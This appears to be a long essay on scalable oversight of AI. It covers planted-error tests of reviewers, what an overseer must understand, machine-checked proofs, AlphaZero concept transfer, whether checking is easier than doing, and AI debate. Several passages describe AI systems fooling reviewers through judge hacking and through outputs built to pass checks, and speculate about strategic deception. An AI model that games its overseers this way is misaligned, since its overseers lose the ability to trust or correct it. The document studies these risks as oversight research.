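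A good test also includes sound work, so that it measures false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of the checks on AI-written code that used 65 planted defects and 69 changes with none planted. The checks stopped 64 of the 65. A reviewer can reject a defective change for an unrelated reason, so the researchers had a language model compare the stated reasons with the planted defects. One reviewer, the "co-lead", had rejected 46 defective changes, 44 of them for the planted defect. False alarms were harder to count because most objections to the other 69 changes identified real weaknesses that nobody had planted.

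The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the experimenters plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and AI reviewers caught between 30 and 71 of them. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that detection generally rose as the planted errors went from subtle to blatant. All these reviewers were AI systems, but a manager's catch rate would depend on the choice of errors in the same way. For example, a test could add a line that copies card numbers to a file or leave out a safeguard against simultaneous refunds.

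Twenty planted errors would be enough to notice a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 20%, since the reviewer would catch about four instead of sixteen. But the planted errors have to resemble the ones the system now makes. If the shop kept planting visible errors after the system had shifted to hidden ones, the reviewer would catch nineteen of the twenty planted errors while missing eight in ten of the real ones.

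Planting errors can also change how carefully people look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that could look up each of a draft's nine figures. Each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so spending 27 minutes to check all nine figures saved time on average only if more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts contained an error. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, though not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted. If people behave similarly, tests with frequent planted errors would overstate how carefully they check on ordinary days. Anthropic reduced this problem by planting a single command per tester and not telling the testers what it was measuring.

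A catch rate matters most for rare, catastrophic errors, but it is also hardest to measure for them. If one output in 100,000 is catastrophic and an organisation reviews 1,000 a year, it will receive one per century on average. An overall catch rate also barely reflects such errors. If one bad output in 1,000 is catastrophic, a reviewer who catches 80% of ordinary mistakes and no catastrophic ones has an overall catch rate of 79.9%.

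A clean record is weak evidence too. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so it takes about 300,000 clean trials to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no errors among 178 claims in a test of AI code review. That would put the upper limit just under 2%, but Kwon declines to cite such a limit because it assumes independent trials. An organisation could instead plant fake catastrophes for its reviewers to catch, but if it planted twenty a year and a real one came once a century, it would mostly learn how its reviewers respond to drills.

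## What an overseer has to understand

The argument that human understanding limits AI-assisted oversight assumes that the person who makes the final decision has to understand something about the case. She might have to understand any of five different things: the *claim* she is approving, the *reasons* why it is true, the *process* that produced the output, the *consequences* of using it, or the *reliability* of whoever vouches for it.

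| Object | What the manager would have to know about the refund code |
|---|---|
| Claim | What "this change stores no card numbers outside the payment database" covers and leaves out |
| Reasons | How the six thousand lines make that claim true |
| Process | What wrote and tested the code, and what its training rewarded |
| Consequences | What will happen to customers' money and data once the code runs |
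| Reliability | How often the reviewing system has been right about changes like this one |

An overseer can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. An engineer who has followed every line of code may understand the reasons for it but miss a consequence, because he doesn't know that the shop's accountants rely on the old file format. The manager may have good figures on the reviewing system's mistakes but be unable to read any code.

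The argument for a ceiling on oversight is strongest if the overseer has to understand the reasons for a claim, which tend to get longer and less familiar as the overseen system gets more capable. Carlsmith's crowd workers, for example, cannot follow the reasons behind claims in string theory. The argument is much weaker if she only has to understand the claim, which can stay short even when the reasons for it run to a thousand pages. If she has to understand the consequences, the strength of the argument depends largely on whether she can try the output out first. The capability gap matters less directly if she has to understand how reliable an assistant is, because counting its mistakes on cases with known answers is no harder when it is more capable, at least up to the level of human experts.

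### Relying on those who know more

People mostly manage without knowing the reasons. In his 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too, even if A lacks B's evidence and could not follow it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the knower in such cases is the group. He also thought that deferring is sometimes more rational for a layperson than insisting on thinking for herself.

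On this view, the manager may approve the refund code if she has good reasons to trust the reviewing system. But each of the physicists understood part of the work, and together they understood all of it. If no person can follow any part of an AI system's reasoning, the manager needs some other reason to trust it.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The judge in a debate between AI systems is in the same position. Goldman listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties with relevant knowledge think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

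Suppose the reviewing system warns that two simultaneous refund requests will both pay out, and the coding system denies it. The manager cannot fully follow their arguments, but she can notice that one side answers every objection and the other changes the subject. Goldman counted this as indirect evidence, but it is weak evidence if a system has learned through judge hacking to appear to answer objections.

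An overseer could ask ten more systems whether they agree. Goldman showed that extra agreement adds no evidence if the others would agree whether or not the claim was true. For example, if a follower always believes what his leader believes, his agreement gives a novice no further reason to believe the leader. Ten copies of one reviewing model come close to this case, since they probably share the same blind spots.

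Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because some statements that only an expert could make become easy for anyone to check later. A novice cannot follow the calculation an astronomer uses to predict an eclipse, but she can look up on the day and see whether it happens. The manager can do something similar by sending two refund requests at once to the test copy of the shop. A track record covers only questions whose answers can eventually be checked, and it is a poor guide to other questions if the system can tell which ones will be checked.

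In a 2009 article on computer simulation, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know every part of it that is relevant to justifying its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if she could never know all those parts, given the kind of being she is. The refund code is opaque to the manager, but she could learn to program. A large weather simulation is essentially opaque to everybody, because nobody lives long enough to follow all its arithmetic.

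If a system is essentially opaque, an overseer could never follow how it produced an output. This is a hard limit for anyone who has to understand the reasons for the output, but an overseer may still be able to judge whether the output is right. Forecasters, for example, oversee weather simulations quite well because they see the next day's weather.

### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, a claim can be separated almost completely from the reasons for it. Mathematicians traditionally accept a theorem after others have read the proof, but this kind of review sometimes fails. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees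 could not certify it as a whole, and Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language that people use to check proofs. It treats a mathematical statement as a *type* and a proof of the statement as a program of that type. In ordinary programming, a type describes what a program takes in and gives back, such as a price and the tax on it. In Lean, a proof that adding two to an even number gives an even number is a program that takes a number and evidence that the number is even, and gives back evidence that the number plus two is even. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof by confirming that every piece of the program has the right type. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the program, and nobody has to follow the argument.

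Somebody does have to understand the statement and the definitions it uses. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the refund code never pays back more than the customer paid, and writes the condition as price − refund ≥ 0. If he declares both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean returns zero for any subtraction that would go negative. The condition then holds for every program, even one that refunds $8 on a $5 purchase, and Lean will accept the proof. A statement can also rest on an assumption that is never true, in which case any conclusion follows from it.

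A famous result can mislead readers in a similar way. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, and released a written version and a Lean formalisation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the theorem establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem. These are two of the four accepted alternatives, and The Rundown AI pointed out that they allow an external force to act on the fluid. Someone who reads only that a fluid can develop infinite speeds might assume that this happens without an external force, which the theorem does not establish.

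Lean also does not check the prose that comes with the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. It takes the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1, and presents a faulty proof of this that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When a user asked a chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the theorem, but the user's argument was still wrong.

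They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m by another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves less, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The researchers also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. Like the result built on Rice's theorem, this is a worst-case result, and it leaves open how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

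The mismatch hardly matters to an overseer who needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma, because she needs the reasons and the version she can read has not been certified.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that checking code accompanied only 127 of the solved problems. For the other 245, readers had to follow the argument or trust the system. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others. A sign error had broken an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on.

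Mathematicians were impressed and alarmed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who produced one of the results, on the Riemann hypothesis, would get an "instant Fields Medal", as Roberts reported in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, argued in a lecture three days after the release that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it alone now harms mathematics.

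Tao's objection would hold even if every manuscript came with flawless Lean code, because the code would prove the claims without giving mathematicians the understanding they want from a proof. An overseer can keep out false theorems without that understanding, but she needs at least some of it to decide which results are worth building on.

### Which oversight questions have precise statements

Machine checking is also becoming quick. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper, and OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook. Even if it is ten times too high, people would have needed more than 13,000 hours. Cook adds that formal verification also works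 outside mathematics, for example to show that a set of security policies is consistent.

Some of the manager's questions can be stated formally. Engineers know how to state the question of whether two simultaneous requests can both pay out, which concerns every possible order of events in a program. They can also state that card numbers never reach a certain file, provided that they can define a card number and model the parts of the system that write files. Other questions have no agreed formal statement, such as whether the refund policy is fair to a customer who lost her receipt and, more importantly, whether the coding system pursues what its developers intended.

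A proof also covers only the properties somebody thought to state. If the manager asks for proofs that refunds are correct and that nobody receives one twice, she may get both proofs for code that leaks every card number. The assistant could help by suggesting properties she had not considered, but she would have no proof that its list was complete.

She also can't read Lean, so she depends on someone else to translate her requirement. She could check the translation by asking for examples of refunds that the formal statement permits. If they included an $8 refund on a $5 purchase, she would see that something was wrong. When she can understand the claim in this way, a stronger system could write far more complicated code without making her decision any harder. In other cases, the argument for a ceiling still mostly holds.

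### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Carter observes in *The Legibility Problem* that people trust the best chess engines because they are unquestionably better than any human, even when their moves make no sense to us. That trust rests on reliability, which anyone can measure by counting wins.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find out whether people could learn some of the reasons too. They worked with AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind that had taught itself chess by playing against itself. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished the line it chose from a line it rejected. Writing z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ for the activity at step t of the two lines, they searched for the vector v that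 solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most entries at zero, so v represents something fairly simple. The researchers treated each such vector as a candidate concept. For concepts that make AlphaZero avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

They then kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Of the remainder, they dropped 27.1% that did not seem distinctive of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Many of the rejected concepts were probably familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so the low survival rate does not mean that people could not have learned them.

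Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took part in the test. They first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
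|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which makes 13 correct out of 52 before the teaching and 24 after it. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle after the teaching. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so practice or easier puzzles in the last phase may explain some of the improvement. But the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles and then chose something else, so the scores may understate what they learned.

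The players' comments suggest that they grasped some of the reasons for AlphaZero's moves as well as some of the moves themselves. In one position, a player made a natural bishop move, whereas AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance. After seeing the continuation, the player explained how the advanced pawn would later help White to attack. He solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, and two of four afterwards. He learned this from examples, without any explanation in words. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), notes that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

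The study is evidence against a limit fixed at what people know today. After a few examples, the best human players could learn at least some ideas that people had not found for themselves. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary overseers, since the researchers chose grandmasters partly because they could generalise from so few examples. The study also doesn't measure oversight. A player who gets better at predicting AlphaZero's moves will also predict its mistakes and approve them. To measure how often players catch mistakes, the researchers would have had to deliberately include positions where AlphaZero was wrong.

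### Metformin and long trials

Regulators have long approved treatments based on their effects. The diabetes drug metformin was developed through a long process, from herbal medicine and chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials. Millions of people have taken it for more than seventy years, and Carter notes that scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Regulators could judge it anyway because a controlled trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not. A difference in their health is evidence about the drug even if no one can explain how it works.

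The regulator still has to know what the trial measured, whether the two groups were alike, and whether the patients resembled those who will take the drug later. These questions are about the claim and the process, and they get no harder if the chemistry is more obscure. An AI-designed drug could go through the same trials.

But trial evidence does not carry over easily to anything except the thing tested. Phenformin is a close chemical relative of metformin, and the United States took it off the market in the late 1970s because it could cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Someone who understood the mechanism might have predicted which drug was more dangerous, but without that understanding, people had to find out from patients. The same problem arises with an AI system that its developers update every few weeks, because one version's record is uncertain evidence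 about the next.

Trials also need time, many similar cases and mistakes that people can survive. The shop can give the new refund code to one customer in a hundred for a month and compare the accounts. A government cannot test a plan this way if it can carry out the plan only once.

In June 2026 Horvitz and West wrote in *Science* about the general problem of human understanding falling behind. Understanding of metformin lagged for decades without much harm, but trials could keep up because it was only one drug. If AI systems propose thousands of drugs a year, regulators will have to choose which ones to test without trial results to guide them. They will need either some grasp of why a drug should work or good evidence that the system proposing it is usually right.

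## Whether checking is easier than doing

Drug trials, test copies of a shop and proof checkers all let people judge work they could not have produced. Optimists about oversight think most work is like this. Christiano argued in 2022 that checking is much easier than producing in nearly every field. When readers asked for examples, he said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and that confirming that general relativity explains what people observe is much easier than inventing it. He thought the same was true in philosophy and alignment research, but he admitted that the evidence there was less objective and that other people's intuitions differed.

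Leike calls the principle "evaluation is easier than generation". He says professional sport exists because spectators who could never play well can still tell who plays well. People who could not build a smartphone can work out which one they prefer.

If checking a task is easier than doing it, an overseer can supervise a system that is better at the task than she is. The easier checking is relative to doing, the more capable that system can be, and an AI assistant can make checking easier still. In Leike's example of a codebase too large for people to search for bugs, a second model generates a claim that a particular input makes a particular line do the wrong thing, and the reviewer only has to check that claim.

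The example relies on a weaker claim than the general principle. Judging one reported bug can be easier than finding it, even if judging the whole codebase is harder than writing it. Leike has said that people probably cannot keep out every bad proposal for aligning AI systems on their own. He is more optimistic that people with AI assistants will be better at evaluating such proposals than they are at producing them.

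### The analogy with NP

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. A problem belongs to NP if there is a checking program V with these properties for every question x:

- if the answer is yes, some short certificate w makes V(x, w) accept;
- if the answer is no, V(x, w) rejects every w.

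"Quickly" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, rather than doubling with each extra digit. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them. Checking the answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. Cook concludes that people can tolerate an unreliable AI system on tasks where checking its answers is far easier than producing them.

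Under this definition, V rejects every certificate when the answer is no, however clever its author, whereas a human overseer may accept a convincing argument for a false claim. The definition also guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. For example, an input that makes a program go wrong is a certificate that the program has a bug, but the claim that it has no bugs covers every possible input and may have no short certificate.

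John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the analogy proves very little. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. He gives an example where checking is harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

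Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can always tell whether a program will halt. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way. Ordinary-looking programs can also be very hard to check. For example, a few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether that program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

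Christiano replies that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. If he asked for one that halts and couldn't understand the one he got, he would ask for a clearer one. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but he could ask for more sand instead. Wentworth answers that this works less well against an adversary, because an output designed to fool the checker will not look like a borderline case.

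### Buyers who do not know what to look for

Wentworth's other argument, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), comes from shopping. He writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, his neck was often sore because his chair, desk and screen made him hold it at an awkward angle. He adjusted without thinking, and the pain came much later. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

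On this view, a buyer without expertise cannot tell good work from bad because knowing what to look at is most of the expertise. Wentworth gives the example of a customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor. Software tools can in principle prove that the code does what the customer wants, but specifying that in the tools' language can take as much work as writing the code. Choosing a fridge is harder still, because Wentworth could not say what would make one fridge the best for him by his own long-term values, and so could not check a proof that it was.

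Several readers objected that he had changed the claim. They pointed out that "easier" does not mean "easy", and that a flawed fridge counts against Christiano's claim only if building a better one would be less work than noticing the flaw. One said they could tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper and a water bottle holds water, but had no idea how to make either. Another argued that fridges are a poor comparison with NP because the difficulty is in stating the problem, which more computing power would not help with.

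The objection is correct that checking is easier than doing, but an overseer still has to catch bad outputs with probability d*. If building a fridge takes a million hours and judging one properly takes a thousand, a buyer with one hour still can't judge it properly. Wentworth also argues that his case needs only one hard-to-check property, if people's survival depends on it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether it is building another AI system.

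Experience might teach buyers what to look for, but people learned only slowly and partially in a similar test by Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues. Participants repeatedly chose between expert and non-expert advice and learned the correct answer after each choice. A model in which people mostly stick with what they did before fitted their behaviour better than one in which they update rationally on the evidence. The participants had no assistant to point out mistakes in the advice, so the result applies most directly to overseers who work alone.

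### Refusing what cannot be checked

An overseer who may refuse an output does not have to determine whether every output is right. An output can be *checkably right*, meaning she can confirm it, *checkably doubtful*, meaning she knows she cannot tell, or *wrong but convincing*, meaning she confidently approves it. One of Wentworth's readers, who distinguished the last two categories, thinks convincing errors are rare with a good reviewer, who will ask for an explanation or a simpler version whenever code is too hard to follow.

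Careful experts sometimes accept convincing errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw, which was an honest mistake.

Refusing removes the doubtful outputs but leaves the convincing errors. Suppose a system answers 100 questions. The overseer can confirm 60 of the answers, cannot decide about 37, and finds 3 wrong ones convincing. She approves 63, of which about 5% are wrong. Now suppose the questions get harder, so that she can confirm only 6 answers and cannot decide about 91, while 3 wrong ones still convince her. She refuses far more than before, but a third of the 9 answers she approves are wrong. If r is the share that is checkably right and e the share that is wrong but convincing, the share of errors among her approvals is

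e / (r + e).

The formula also applies to an overseer who sends work back until she gets something she can approve, provided that each attempt is independent of the last. If a question has no answer that she could confirm, r is 0 and the formula gives 1, so anything she eventually approves is certain to be wrong. Being able to reject answers therefore protects her only if she can also give up on the question.

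Refusing doubtful outputs also means rejecting some good ones. Leike thinks these losses matter much less than wrong approvals, since developers can make up for them by using more computing power on further attempts. This works as long as some good answers are also checkable. If the overseer can't check any of the good answers, more attempts won't help.

So the right to refuse gives the optimists part of what they want. People can own a system far above their oversight threshold and avoid much of the danger by using only the outputs they can confirm, but this does not raise that threshold. Refusing can also do harm. A shop that rejects new refund code may be left with its old code while a less careful competitor moves ahead, and people could die if a plan to stop an epidemic is refused.

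### Why selection concentrates errors

Even when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewer, the errors left after review are more likely to be ones she cannot see. Suppose 500 code changes are faulty. The reviewer notices the fault 98% of the time in 490 of them and never notices it in the other 10. She misses about 10 of the 490, along with all 10 of the others. Changes with faults she cannot see therefore rise from 2% of the faulty changes before review to about half of those left afterwards.

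The effect grows when someone searches for outputs that pass. Suppose each candidate's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the reviewer's error, and both vary independently around an average of zero in a bell-shaped way, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E. Among candidates with a score of s, the average error is

s × σ_E² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²).

If the reviewer is accurate, σ_E is small and a high score mostly reflects quality. If her errors vary three times as much as quality does, nine-tenths of a high score is error. The highest scores also tend to come from the subjects she judges worst, because scores vary most there. A developer who generates thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones will therefore collect mistakes in those subjects. Training on human approval pushes the system itself toward the same mistakes.

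Wentworth has made a similar argument by counting. Of all the possible ten-page proposals for aligning AI that would look good to a human reviewer, only a tiny fraction would be good, since being good is a further and complicated requirement. Someone else in the same debate illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a system that picks a promising one at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one. Giving the reviewer more time would reduce the number that look promising, but that person guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ would remain even after five years of study.

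Christiano objected that the same count would apply to proposals by human authors. He suggested imagining how delegating the work to sociopathic people would go instead. He thinks fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing the work when the evaluation is short, but that doing good work soon becomes easier once evaluations are long and well-informed critics point out holes. Wentworth answered that human authors can trust the process that led them to an idea, while an AI system could fake a process that people find readable.

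The count assumes that the system picks at random from everything that looks good, which real systems do not do. It does show that a fallible reviewer's approval is not enough, and that part of the evidence has to come from how the system arrived at its proposal. People still disagree about how much improving review would help. Christiano summarized Wentworth's position as the claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is nearly perfect. Christiano found this claim obviously wrong, and Wentworth agreed that it was the crux of their disagreement.

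An attacker can also choose where to hide a flaw, while the reviewer has to look everywhere. Christiano's remedy is to have AI systems search for flaws too, because a correct report of a security hole is easy to confirm. He looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples, so not having seen one is weak evidence. He pointed to juries, which he considers notoriously unreliable even though lawyers on each side point out the other's errors.

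If a reviewer cannot follow the explanation of a security hole in software, the person or system reporting it can settle the dispute by using the hole to break in. An objection to a philosophical argument or a legal case cannot be demonstrated this way, so Christiano's evidence from code may not carry over to philosophy or law.

### Which tasks people can check

Tasks vary greatly in how hard they are to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku puzzles as an example that is easy to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes one line, but testing it takes years.

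*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" groups together very different tasks, much as "non-raven" groups together very different birds. Wei's diet, for example, is hard to check, but a long enough trial would do it. A trial would not help Wentworth choose a fridge, because he cannot say what it should measure.

| Task | What the overseer can check now | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
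| Code with tests | Whether it passes the tests | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Machine-checked proof | That the formal statement follows | Whether it says what people meant |
| Research plan | Whether the steps are feasible and consistent | Whether the results will matter |
| Forecast | Whether the reasoning is plausible | Whether it comes true, and whether that was luck |
| Argument that a system is safe | Whether a particular objection is sound | Objections that nobody has found |

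Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, notes that people can run code and have language models write many of the tests, which verifies larger systems "to an extent". Wei thinks any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works properly. This is true of the parts a visitor can see, but not of hidden faults such as the leaked card numbers. Good tests would catch the leak, but a model that missed it when writing the code may miss it again when writing the tests. Wei advises preparing tests in advance, as competition organizers prepare an answer key.

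He also proposes a "verifier's law", that AI systems are easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easier to verify. If he is right, systems will improve fastest on the work people can check best, which favours oversight. But once a system becomes very good at that work, people may also use it for work they cannot check.

Research plans are harder to check because their results arrive late. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports that AI researchers commonly argue that even peer review often cannot show how much an idea will matter. One of Wentworth's readers, an engineer with 45 years of experience, listed inventions such as zeppelins and supersonic airliners whose faults became clear only after people had built and sold them. Even failure may not show what was wrong. If a hundred people each make one part of a product and the product doesn't work, the person who made a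 connector may never learn whether that part was to blame.

AI developers have found such tasks difficult to supervise. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that his team at Anthropic made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although much of its scalable oversight research in 2025 focused on them. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labelled answers don't benefit from reasoning. If so, the lack of progress may be due more to the test tasks than to the methods. He adds that people can still read and understand what current models produce, and that many of today's methods depend on this.

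A forecast is easy to check once its date arrives, but a single result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and another flips a coin. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, an overseer needs about 265 results. She can collect that many within a year from daily weather forecasts, but not from forecasts of a new economic policy's effects.

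An argument that an AI system is safe combines most of these difficulties. It has to cover every situation the system might face, and the system may be trying to pass the review. If the argument is wrong, people may find out only when the system causes harm. The overseer can still confirm each sound objection, so assistants can help her reject bad safety arguments. But an argument may be unsound even if the assistants find no objection to it.

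## How debate could let a judge decide what she cannot work out

An overseer can learn from hearing no objection to an argument only if a capable critic tried hard to find one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supplying that critic by training two equally capable AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, and rewarding each system only for winning.

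In the simplest version, both systems see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by self-play, as AlphaZero learned chess. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answer directly, because a system trained against an opponent should already give the answer it can best defend. People can't judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human judge's verdicts.

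"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither side has listed everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures, because each reply addresses one point and leaves out the rest. If Alice had answered "Hawaii, then", she would have lost by conceding that Alaska was not the best choice.

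All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical question, but offer Go as an example in its favour. A novice cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from it and count the score at the end.

### How a disagreement narrows

For a more exact example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The rules require her to split her count into two halves, and Bob to say which half is wrong.

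| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up, and then that 15 is 3 × 5. She has refuted a claim about sixteen numbers by looking at one of them. With about a million numbers, the debate would take twenty rounds. If Alice's count had been right, Bob would have had no half with a wrong count to point to, and he would have lost.

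Irving and colleagues used such games to compare debate with ordinary checking. A judge who checks one submitted answer can handle questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. If Bob may object to the answer, she can handle a larger class, made up of questions about whether some answer survives every possible objection. Each further turn adds a level to this hierarchy of classes. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

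The judge does only quick work throughout. If the result carried over to people, the oversight threshold would rise with the ability of the debaters, and human understanding would not be a hard limit. But Irving and colleagues present the link to people only as an analogy, and they do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### A million steps and 23 bits

The judge follows every round of the game about primes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate she has to read. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no entries) that a judge must look up to reach the right verdict, however the dishonest side plays.

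The main tool is *cross-examination*. A computation can be represented as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice claims the circuit's final answer is 0.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her list or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If she wrote 1 for the final gate, he can simply point to that.
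3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, looks up Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and applies the rule.

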